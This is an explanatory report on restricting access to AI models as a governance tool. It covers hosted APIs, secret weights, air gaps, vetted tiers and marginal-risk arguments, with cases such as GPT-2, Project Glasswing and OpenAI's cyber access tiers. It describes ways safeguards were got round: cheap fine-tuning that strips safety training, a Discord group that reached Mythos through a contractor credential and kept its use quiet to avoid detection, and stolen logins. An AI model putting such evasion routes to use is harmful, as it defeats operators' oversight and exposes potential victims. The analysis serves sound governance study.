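# Restricting access to AI models as a means of governance: hosted access, secret weights and air gaps

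## What can the operator of an AI model restrict?

The operator of an AI model is the organisation that runs it. This is often the company that developed the model, but it can also be a cloud provider or a customer. The operator can decide who uses the model, keep its underlying files secret, and limit which networks it can reach. Many AI safety policies assume that these powers limit harm.

### Weights, inference and the API

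A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

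Using a trained model is called inference. A computer loads the weights, takes in a question and calculates an answer. This needs far less hardware than training, but a big model still needs a lot. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. Even at reduced numerical precision, it needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, before servers and electricity. Renting chips from a cloud company avoids the upfront cost, and some small models run on a personal computer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without permission.

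Most people use AI models through hosted access, which means the weights stay on servers that the operator controls and users never get a copy. They type into an app such as ChatGPT, or they use software that sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface).

Suppose a company's software uses Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI developer Anthropic released in June 2026, through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The software sends text over the internet with credentials that identify the company's account, and the server checks that the account has permission to use the model. A safety classifier, which is a smaller automated system, scans the request for dangerous content. If it finds nothing to block, the model produces its answer piece by piece, and the server sends the text back to the customer. According to AWS's documentation for the model, a classifier can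 block a request before the model starts, in which case the customer pays nothing, or cut off an answer partway, in which case the customer pays for the text produced so far. The software then receives a refusal notice that names the category of restriction.

With hosted access, a user sends text to the model and receives text back, but never receives the weights. The whole computation runs on a machine where the operator can stop it.

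### Users, secrecy and reach

A company that offers hosted access usually decides who may use the model and also keeps its weights secret, so the two powers are easy to confuse. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes them. "Use controls" govern who may use a system, for what purpose and with which of its abilities. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop a user from getting around those limits by altering the system or building another version of it.

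Controls on how people use a model depend on controls on who can copy its weights. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply with requests the developer trained it to refuse, or pass the weights to someone who would have failed the developer's customer vetting. Shevlane traces this to the dual nature of software. Weights are both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Hosted access lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

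Holding back only some of the information tends to work badly. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive outputs. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who wanted the full chatbot could find substitute code online, so the omission stopped only those who did not bother to look, including people with harmless uses.

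Shevlane wrote about what people do with a model. Newer models also take actions themselves, such as browsing the web or running programs, so an operator has to decide what the model can reach. Network isolation means any limit on what a model, or the computer it runs on, can contact. A common form is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Many sandboxes keep some network connection, for instance so that the model can download software it needs for a task.

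An air gap is the strictest form of network isolation. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical one, so a person has to carry data across, for example on a USB stick. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to this wording. The addition is sensible because a computer with no cable may still have Wi-Fi. Commercial usage is looser. IBM's *What is an air gap?* includes "logical" and "cloud" air gaps as well as physical ones, but cautions that the first two offer less robust security.

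A filtered connection is not an air gap. If a firewall automatically passes traffic to even one approved address, the system has an automated connection and doesn't meet CISA's definition. The distinction matters because somebody can make a mistake in the filter's rules, and an approved address can lead on to an unapproved one. Physically disconnecting the system avoids both risks.

People also build air gaps for two opposite reasons. A developer may want to contain a model it does not yet trust while testing it. A bank or a defence ministry may want to keep outsiders out, sometimes including the company that supplied the model. The wiring may be identical, but different parties control the model. A developer keeps all its powers over a model in its own test lab. On a customer's isolated network, the customer is the operator, and the vendor cannot see requests, update a safety classifier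 remotely or cut off a user. These limits create particular difficulties for models on military networks.

### From internal use to open weights

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels at which developers can share a model, in a table adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani. At the first level, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. At the second, people can use it through a particular app, and at the third, through an API. At the fourth, the API also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own needs, while the weights stay with the operator. At the fifth, the developer publishes the weights. The sixth adds the training data and code under a licence that restricts use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. Models on the first four levels are called closed, while those whose weights anyone may download and run are called open-weight.

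Vetted access is hosted access for approved users or organisations only. It has no separate row in that table because it is an app or an API that fewer people can use, but it has become important. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. An operator can therefore run a public service and a vetted one on the same weights at the same time.

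Each level leaves the operator with different powers:

| Level of access | Example | What the operator keeps | What it loses for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Flamingo (Google) | Choice of users, secrecy of the weights, control of the model's reach | Nothing |
| Vetted hosted access | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Choice of users and secrecy; customers who connect the model to their own software share control of its reach | The answers already sent |
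| Public access through an app | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | All three powers, though it now has to find and remove bad users instead of admitting good ones | The answers already sent |
| Public access through an API | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Power to close accounts, and secrecy; customers' software settles much of the model's reach | The answers already sent |
| API with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same, plus a say over which changes customers may make | The answers already sent |
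| Open weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Its training data and code, its own hosted service, and any legal rights under a licence | All three powers over every copy that others hold |
| Weights, data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) | At most, legal rights under a licence | The same, plus secrecy about how it made the model |

An operator can return to a more restrictive level in this table from any of the hosted levels, but not after publishing the weights. It can close a public API or restrict it to vetted customers, and the change takes effect for everyone at once. People keep the answers they have already received, which can be useful for training rival models, but the operator regains control of the model itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down a model whose weights have been published, which deters casual users,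 but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

The table also shows that an operator can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control over what the model can affect. In an app, the operator chooses whether the model can search the web or run code. Through an API, the model's answer goes to the customer's program, which may turn it into an email, a payment or a command on another computer. The operator can refuse further requests, but it has no direct control over what the customer's software does with answers already sent.

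### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI tried both open weights and hosted access within a year and a half. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It held back the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and released a much smaller one. MIT Technology Review found that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

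The decision grew into a staged release. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The pauses were meant to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the process. In that time, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the May version to 6.72 for the August one and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted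 that it could not be aware of every threat.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI several chances to stop, but it could not recall a version it had already released. If the May version had proved dangerous, OpenAI could have withheld the August one, but people would still have had the May version. Other groups had also replicated GPT-2, and OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them by August.

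OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a much more capable model than GPT-2, private. In June 2020 it launched an API in private beta, reviewed each proposed application before it could go live, and promised to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation (OpenAI, 2020). Only one of its three reasons for choosing an API concerned misuse: with an open-source release, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications." OpenAI also said that selling access would help pay for research, and that the models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway. Commercial interest and caution both favoured an API, so the choice is weak evidence of how much safety mattered to OpenAI.

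The rules excluded targeted political advertising, for example, and Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that OpenAI could enforce them by monitoring use and withdrawing access. But in September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, so OpenAI was no longer the only company offering the model to users.

### Who holds the controls of Claude Fable?

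Such sharing is now common and can be complicated. Customers can get Claude Fable from Anthropic, its developer, or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) also offers the vetted Mythos version. Within Amazon's cloud, customers can choose which company operates the model. Amazon operates Bedrock, which offers models from many developers. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon bills for it, as AWS (2026) explains.

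According to AWS's *Data protection* page, when a developer offers a model through Bedrock, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon's team runs and the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot see the logs or the text that customers send and receive. It has to rely on Amazon's security as well as its own to protect the model.

Anthropic still sets conditions. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it put the model in a special category for models whose abilities create elevated risk, and required all prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days. The rules in Anthropic's *Covered Models* "follow the model" onto every cloud platform. At first this weakened the separation between Amazon and Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to agree to send their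 prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff might review them. Earlier Claude models on Bedrock had no such condition.

The later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which cover Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, replaced that arrangement. Under these terms, Amazon keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and Anthropic gets none of the traffic. Amazon can also suspend a customer that breaks the rules or ignores its questions.

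Customers also have some control. If a customer has set its account to keep no data, Bedrock blocks its requests to any model that requires data retention. Banks and other regulated businesses found it hard to choose between keeping no data and using these models, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered them an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any alert to the customer's staff, without anyone at Anthropic needing to look at the records.

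Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and uses Fable to prepare a cyberattack. Anthropic's classifiers may block the requests. If they don't, the contract determines who can notice the misuse. Under the standard Bedrock terms it is Amazon's reviewers, and under the newer scheme it is the bank's own security team. Anthropic might never see the conversation, even though it built the model and knows most about what it can do.

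## How is restricting access supposed to limit harm?

Amazon's reviewers, Anthropic's classifiers and the bank's security team can all act against the thief because the thief is using a model on somebody else's servers. The idea that this makes AI safer is older than these products. Shevlane called it "structured access" and argued for it in detail.

### Structured access

Shevlane concludes from DialoGPT that publishing some information and keeping the rest secret works for plain facts, but not for code and weights. A country can share some details of its nuclear arsenal and keep the number of warheads private. But code and weights are "how to" information with many uses, and no portion of them lets a person do only the good things. Releasing a weaker model is also a crude solution. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at writing in general.

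Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Shevlane considers this serious because developers are bad at forecasting what a technology will do, and because its effects can change later, for instance when another invention makes the model more dangerous.

His alternative is hosted access, which he compares to laboratories that print DNA to order. A researcher sends in a sequence, and the laboratory checks that it is safe and sends back the DNA without giving the researcher access to the printer.

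A developer can build some controls into the model itself, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. If it hosts the model, it can also control who uses it and for what. Suppose a developer doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medicine from the training data, but that would also make the model useless to a medical student. If it hosts the model, it can keep the medical data and turn away customers who want to build a diagnosis service. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 applications worked this way. They would probably have allowed a chatbot that answered only maths questions, but OpenAI was keen to prevent open-ended chatbots. An operator can loosen such rules as easily as it can tighten them, and in November 2022 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

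Developers could try to put similar controls into copies that run on users' own machines. Shevlane reviews several methods, including encrypted weights that work only with a secret key and models built so that any change to the weights ruins their performance. He calls this approach "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the machine and the developer can't see what happens on it. He would reserve it for products such as self-driving cars, which can't rely on a constant connection.

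### What a host can do that a publisher can't

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists seven powers that a developer has over a model it hosts but loses over downloaded copies. The table compares these powers with the weaker options the developer still has after it publishes the weights.

| Power | How a host can use it | What a publisher of weights can still do |
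|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Scan requests and answers for signs of abuse | Watch modified versions that people post publicly |
| Limit rates | Cap the requests an account can send, which slows mass-produced spam and attempts to copy the model from its answers | Nothing, since the user's hardware sets the pace |
| Detect unusual activity | Compare an account with others and with its own past | Look for patterns on similar hosted models and guess |
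| Revoke access | Close an account, or withdraw one ability from everyone | Ask download sites to remove the model |
| Update safeguards | Install a better safety classifier for all users at once | Publish a corrected version that users may ignore |
| Investigate | Trace an incident to an account through stored records | Hide a "fingerprint" in the weights, which is hard to preserve when others modify them |
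| Discontinue the model | Switch it off | Stop distributing it |

These powers are more useful together. Suppose an account starts asking for ways to break into the software that runs a hospital's pumps. A classifier flags the requests, and an investigator finds ten more accounts using the same payment card. The host closes all eleven accounts and adjusts the classifier to catch the wording that got past it. If the developer had published the model's weights instead, it might never have learned that anyone was making such requests.

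The table simplifies the division between hosts and publishers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that people run open-weight models on their own computers, on general rented servers, or through dedicated hosting services such as Together and Amazon Bedrock. A dedicated service knows which models its customers are using, so a developer can ask it to help with monitoring, but the developer cannot monitor people who run the model at home.

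Operators of closed models can also give up some control by letting users fine-tune them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. They needed only ten examples and spent less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that keeping weights secret leaves a basic weakness in place. Toh and Jain reply that a host can detect such an attack and cut the attacker off, which it can't do once the attacker has the weights. They are right about this difference, but it only helps if the host notices the attack.

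### What has to be true for this to work?

A host's powers reduce harm only if the people who want to cause it need the host's model, and often they don't. Modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Stricter rules on a closed image generator would barely affect the production of these images.

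The operator must also be able to identify these users and recognise what they are doing. Recognising misuse is difficult when a harmful request looks the same as a harmless one. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws, which both attackers and the people paid to stop them need to do. Later sections cover how well operators identify and block misusers in practice.

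Restricting access limits harm only if the users whom the operator blocks have no good substitute. This condition is hard to meet because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

Finally, the operator has to be willing to act. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society warned that a closed model would not deliver its potential safety benefits without adequate monitoring or enforcement. They also found it hard to tell how often closed models achieve those benefits in practice. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) doubt that companies have the right incentives, especially where caution conflicts with their duties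 to shareholders. A company loses revenue when it blocks a paying customer, and if the alarm was false, that customer had done nothing wrong.

### An illustrative formula

A simple formula shows how these assumptions interact. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

Share of misuse prevented = s × b × (1 − d × e)

Here s is the share of misuse that goes through the operator's model, and b is the share of that misuse the operator blocks, which depends on how well it can identify users and detect what they do, and on whether it is willing to act. d is the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute, and e is how useful the substitute is to them compared with the original.

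If there are 100 equally harmful attempts at misuse, with s = 0.7, b = 0.8, d = 0.5 and e = 0.6, then 70 go through the operator, which blocks 56. Half of the blocked users give up. The other 28 switch to a substitute that is 60% as useful, and cause about as much harm as 17 of the original attempts would have. The operator has therefore prevented roughly 39% of the total harm.

Now suppose a good open-weight model appears, nine in ten blocked users switch to it (d = 0.9), and it is almost as useful (e = 0.95). The share prevented falls to about 8%, though the operator works as hard as before. Even a perfect filter (b = 1) would raise it only to about 10%, whereas in the first case it would have raised the share from 39% to 49%.

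The operator has the most control over b. Other developers' decisions largely determine d and e, and can also reduce s if misusers stop trying to use the hosted model. This is one reason Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expected that controlling the spread of AI would become less feasible as more organisations learned to build advanced systems.

The formula treats all misusers alike, but they differ in skill and resources. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. An ordinary user may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but if one professional team removes them and posts the result, everyone else can download it. In the formula, this could raise d for thousands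 of people.

The formula also treats usefulness as a smooth quantity. If an attack has one very hard step, a substitute that is 95% as good on average may still fail at that step and be useless to the attacker. And the formula leaves out the harm to legitimate users whom an operator blocks by mistake.

### The value of delay

The biggest omission in the case for restricting access is how costs change over time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that building the most capable model gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. She thinks that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy of permanently keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from everyone therefore has to become steadily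 more intrusive. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She still sees value in restricting access for a limited time. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the wide spread of that ability, when people know what is coming and can prepare.

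Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and an open-weight model will be able to do the same nine months later. If hospitals fix the flaws in six months, the open-weight model arrives too late to exploit them. If they do nothing, the restriction only postpones the attacks. So the restriction can prevent attacks even when it looks nearly pointless by the formula, which gives something like 8% after nine months.

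So the value of delay depends heavily on people the operator doesn't control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many things they could do, from screening DNA orders to keeping offline backups, but finds little concrete evidence of how well these measures work against harms from AI. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

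### Does restriction push misuse out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction can make matters worse. If people can't get a capable model through an approved route, he expects some to use unapproved tools and others to move to foreign providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. This shifts activity that could have been audited to places where almost nobody can audit it.

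He offers two main pieces of evidence that people behave this way. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but they are only indirect evidence about withheld weights, because one concerns hardware and the other workplace rules. Neither measures whether harm rose or fell overall.

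In the formula, the share prevented can fall to zero but not below it as long as d and e are no greater than 1. To show that restriction increases misuse, Gomes would also need to show that e exceeds 1, meaning that blocked users do more damage with the substitute than they would have done with the original. This is possible, since a criminal might fine-tune a downloaded model for fraud, or act more boldly because no company is keeping records. If d were 0.9 and e were 1.3, with the other numbers unchanged, misuse would rise by about 10%.

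Kembery and colleagues point out that once people can download a model's weights, decision-makers know less about who is using the model and for what.

Gomes objects mainly to restriction "without governed alternatives", not to every restriction. He thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people where auditors can see them, though not those determined to avoid oversight. He would prefer to allow wide distribution of weights and build the controls into the chips that run them. He concedes that most existing hardware can't support such controls, and that older chips would stay in use for years.

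### Who gets to decide?

Another objection is that hosted access concentrates power. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour, even as people come to rely on such models for information and communication. The problem is worse in countries that can't easily build an alternative. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that cloud companies rent out, in only 39 countries, of which just 30 had regions offering the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, organisations often have to choose between running a small open-weight model locally and sending their data abroad.

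Shevlane anticipated this criticism. He replies that the developer needn't make the final decision, because governments can set rules for access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also questions whether publishing weights spreads power. Somebody who downloads a model can use it as they like but gains no say over how others use it. If a community voted to forbid some use of AI, freely available weights would make its decision harder to enforce. And a tool that anyone can get may still mostly help people who already have authority. He gives the example of handcuffs, which help police officers make arrests because the law allows officers to use them. Selling handcuffs to everybody doesn't spread the power to arrest. Similarly, an employee has no authority to put the boss under AI surveillance.

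These are good replies to the claim that open weights automatically make society more equal, but they don't show that hosted access is accountable. That depends on whether anyone has set up the outside rules Shevlane has in mind.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that government restrictions on AI models tend to escalate. If open-weight models are only months behind the restricted ones, a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce has to restrict open-weight models too, and then perhaps require a licence for each release. They recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.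 They would rather put the effort into stronger defences, though they accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run.

### Added risk

How much harm a restriction can prevent depends partly on what people could do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing tools. If an open-weight model explains something about a virus that is also on Wikipedia, withholding the model does little to stop people from learning it.

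Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing whether open models add to the risk of misuse has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and who would carry it out, then the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

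They also worked through two cases. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had tools for this, there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same technology with better access to their own systems. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and the images had already harmed victims.

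The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current models. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models have brought real improvements in finding flaws and might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers still lack the measurements to apply it with confidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk from open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

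Judging releases one at a time can also let risk build up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise a risk by a tolerable 5%, it ends up 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation.

### The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

Under the added-risk test, the case against publishing is strongest when a model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can, which is the situation Toh and Jain have in mind. They accept that open weights help researchers, protect private data and serve languages that big companies neglect, and they favour continuing to publish the weights of less capable models. But they think the most capable models could do too much damage for a developer to give up every means of responding.

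Supporters of restricting access also argue that safety tests reveal little once the weights are public, because the developer tests only the original model and people soon have many modified versions that nobody has tested. Researchers have removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using less than $200 of computing.

Another argument for restricting access is that publication is irreversible. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, waiting leaves the developer free to publish or withhold it later. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, caution against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. Bateman and colleagues, however, knew of no compelling evidence in 2024 that a major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. Another drawback of waiting is that researchers and small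 companies go without the model in the meantime.

Part of this case has support from Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and publishes weights. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it, so it would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted model. They also recommend that the developer suspend the release if a model crosses one of their "red lines", for example on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

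Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and released GLM-5.3 in stages, so it could have stopped at any point before publishing the full weights. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

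## Can an operator keep out the people it wants to exclude?

Z.AI's staged release depended on its first partners keeping GLM-5.3 to themselves. All vetted access relies on similar trust. The operator decides whom to admit, but afterwards it mostly sees accounts and can't be sure that the person using an account is the one it approved.

### How admission works

The operator of an ordinary chatbot knows little about its users. Opening an account may take only an email address or a phone number, and a subscription also requires a payment card. Before giving access to more dangerous abilities, the operator can ask for proof of identity, or ask a company what it does and why it needs the model. The strictest operators take no applications and pick their customers themselves. Operators can also refuse traffic from certain countries, or offer the same model with different safeguards to different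 groups.

| Check | What the operator learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Somebody controls an email address or phone number | Who that is, and how many other accounts they have |
| Payment | A card or bank account works | Whether the payer is the user |
| Regional block | Where a connection appears to come from | Where the user really is |
| Identity check | A real person or company applied | What they will do later, and who else uses their login |
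| Ownership rule | Who owns the customer, as far as records show | Hidden owners, and customers who resell the service |
| Approved-customer list | The operator trusts this organisation | Which employees and contractors use the model |

Once the operator has approved a customer, the server usually checks only a credential. For requests sent by software, this is often an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. If an engineer at an approved company gives the key to a friend, the friend's requests look like the company's.

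### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. In outside tests, Mythos became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take an expert more than ten hours. That network had weak security and no active defenders, and Mythos failed in a simulation of industrial equipment.

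Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them first. Anthropic therefore gave organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing access to the model for cybersecurity work only. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

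Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, though its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous models, did not require it to.

Anthropic also relied on vetting in place of some other safeguards. Classifiers flagged three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing an exploit; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic monitored the alerts but did not block the requests, so that trusted defenders could do their work. It planned to block the first kind, and often the second, in any similar model that it released to everyone.

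Exempting a trusted partner from filters makes sense, since a filter that stops people from writing exploits also stops much of the testing that defenders do. But it makes admitting the wrong person more dangerous. Somebody who steals a partner's login gets a very capable model without the blocking that a member of the public would face.

Through the programme, Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

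### The Discord group

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and documentation it had viewed. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

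An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explains how the group reportedly got in. Its members look for information about unreleased models on Discord, a chat service. One of them had permission to use Anthropic's models through work for a contractor that evaluated them. The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had exposed that format. The source told Bloomberg that the group built simple websites with Mythos and avoided cybersecurity prompts, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

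Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond that environment. It did not confirm the guessed address, the date of first use, the group's harmless intentions or its access to other models. Those details come from Bloomberg's reporting, and the last two come largely from somebody close to the group, who had an obvious reason to make it sound harmless.

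The contractor's existing permission probably mattered more than the guessed address that The Next Web emphasised, because a correct guess would normally get an outsider no further than a login prompt. If Bloomberg's account is right, a credential issued for evaluating some models also worked for a model that its holder was not supposed to use. The failure shows that people outside the list of approved partners could reach the model. It doesn't show that vetted access can't work, because this problem has a standard security remedy, which is to give each account access only to what its job requires.

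David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, went much further. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, that a leak was bound to happen, and that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. The first two claims are reasonable guesses. The claim about China is weaker, because the forum had a member with a valid login and Lindner offered no evidence that Chinese agents had one too. They may well have found another route, but the Discord case is little evidence of that.

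Meanwhile, the restrictions kept out some people who arguably should have had the model. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group was using Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had access to it.

### Checking identities at scale

OpenAI, by contrast, expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams on 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it would rely on identity checks and objective criteria, which it would automate over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this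 as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

An individual can apply by verifying their identity online, and a company can ask its OpenAI representative to admit a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users get fewer refusals from existing models. Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber required further proof that the applicant worked in cyber defence, and OpenAI first offered it only to a limited set of security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's approach therefore differed most from Anthropic's in the lower tiers.

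In May, OpenAI illustrated the tiers with its next model, GPT-5.5. A user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary model refuses, but offers to help check whether a system is vulnerable. For a user in the trusted programme, it writes the exploit and a test server to try it on. If that user then asks it to attack a live website, it refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, complies. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetted users mainly got permission to use abilities that the public model already had.

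OpenAI still blocked trusted users from some activities, such as stealing credentials and deploying malware. From June, it also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into entering their passwords on fake pages. Someone who steals a verified user's login can get around the identity check.

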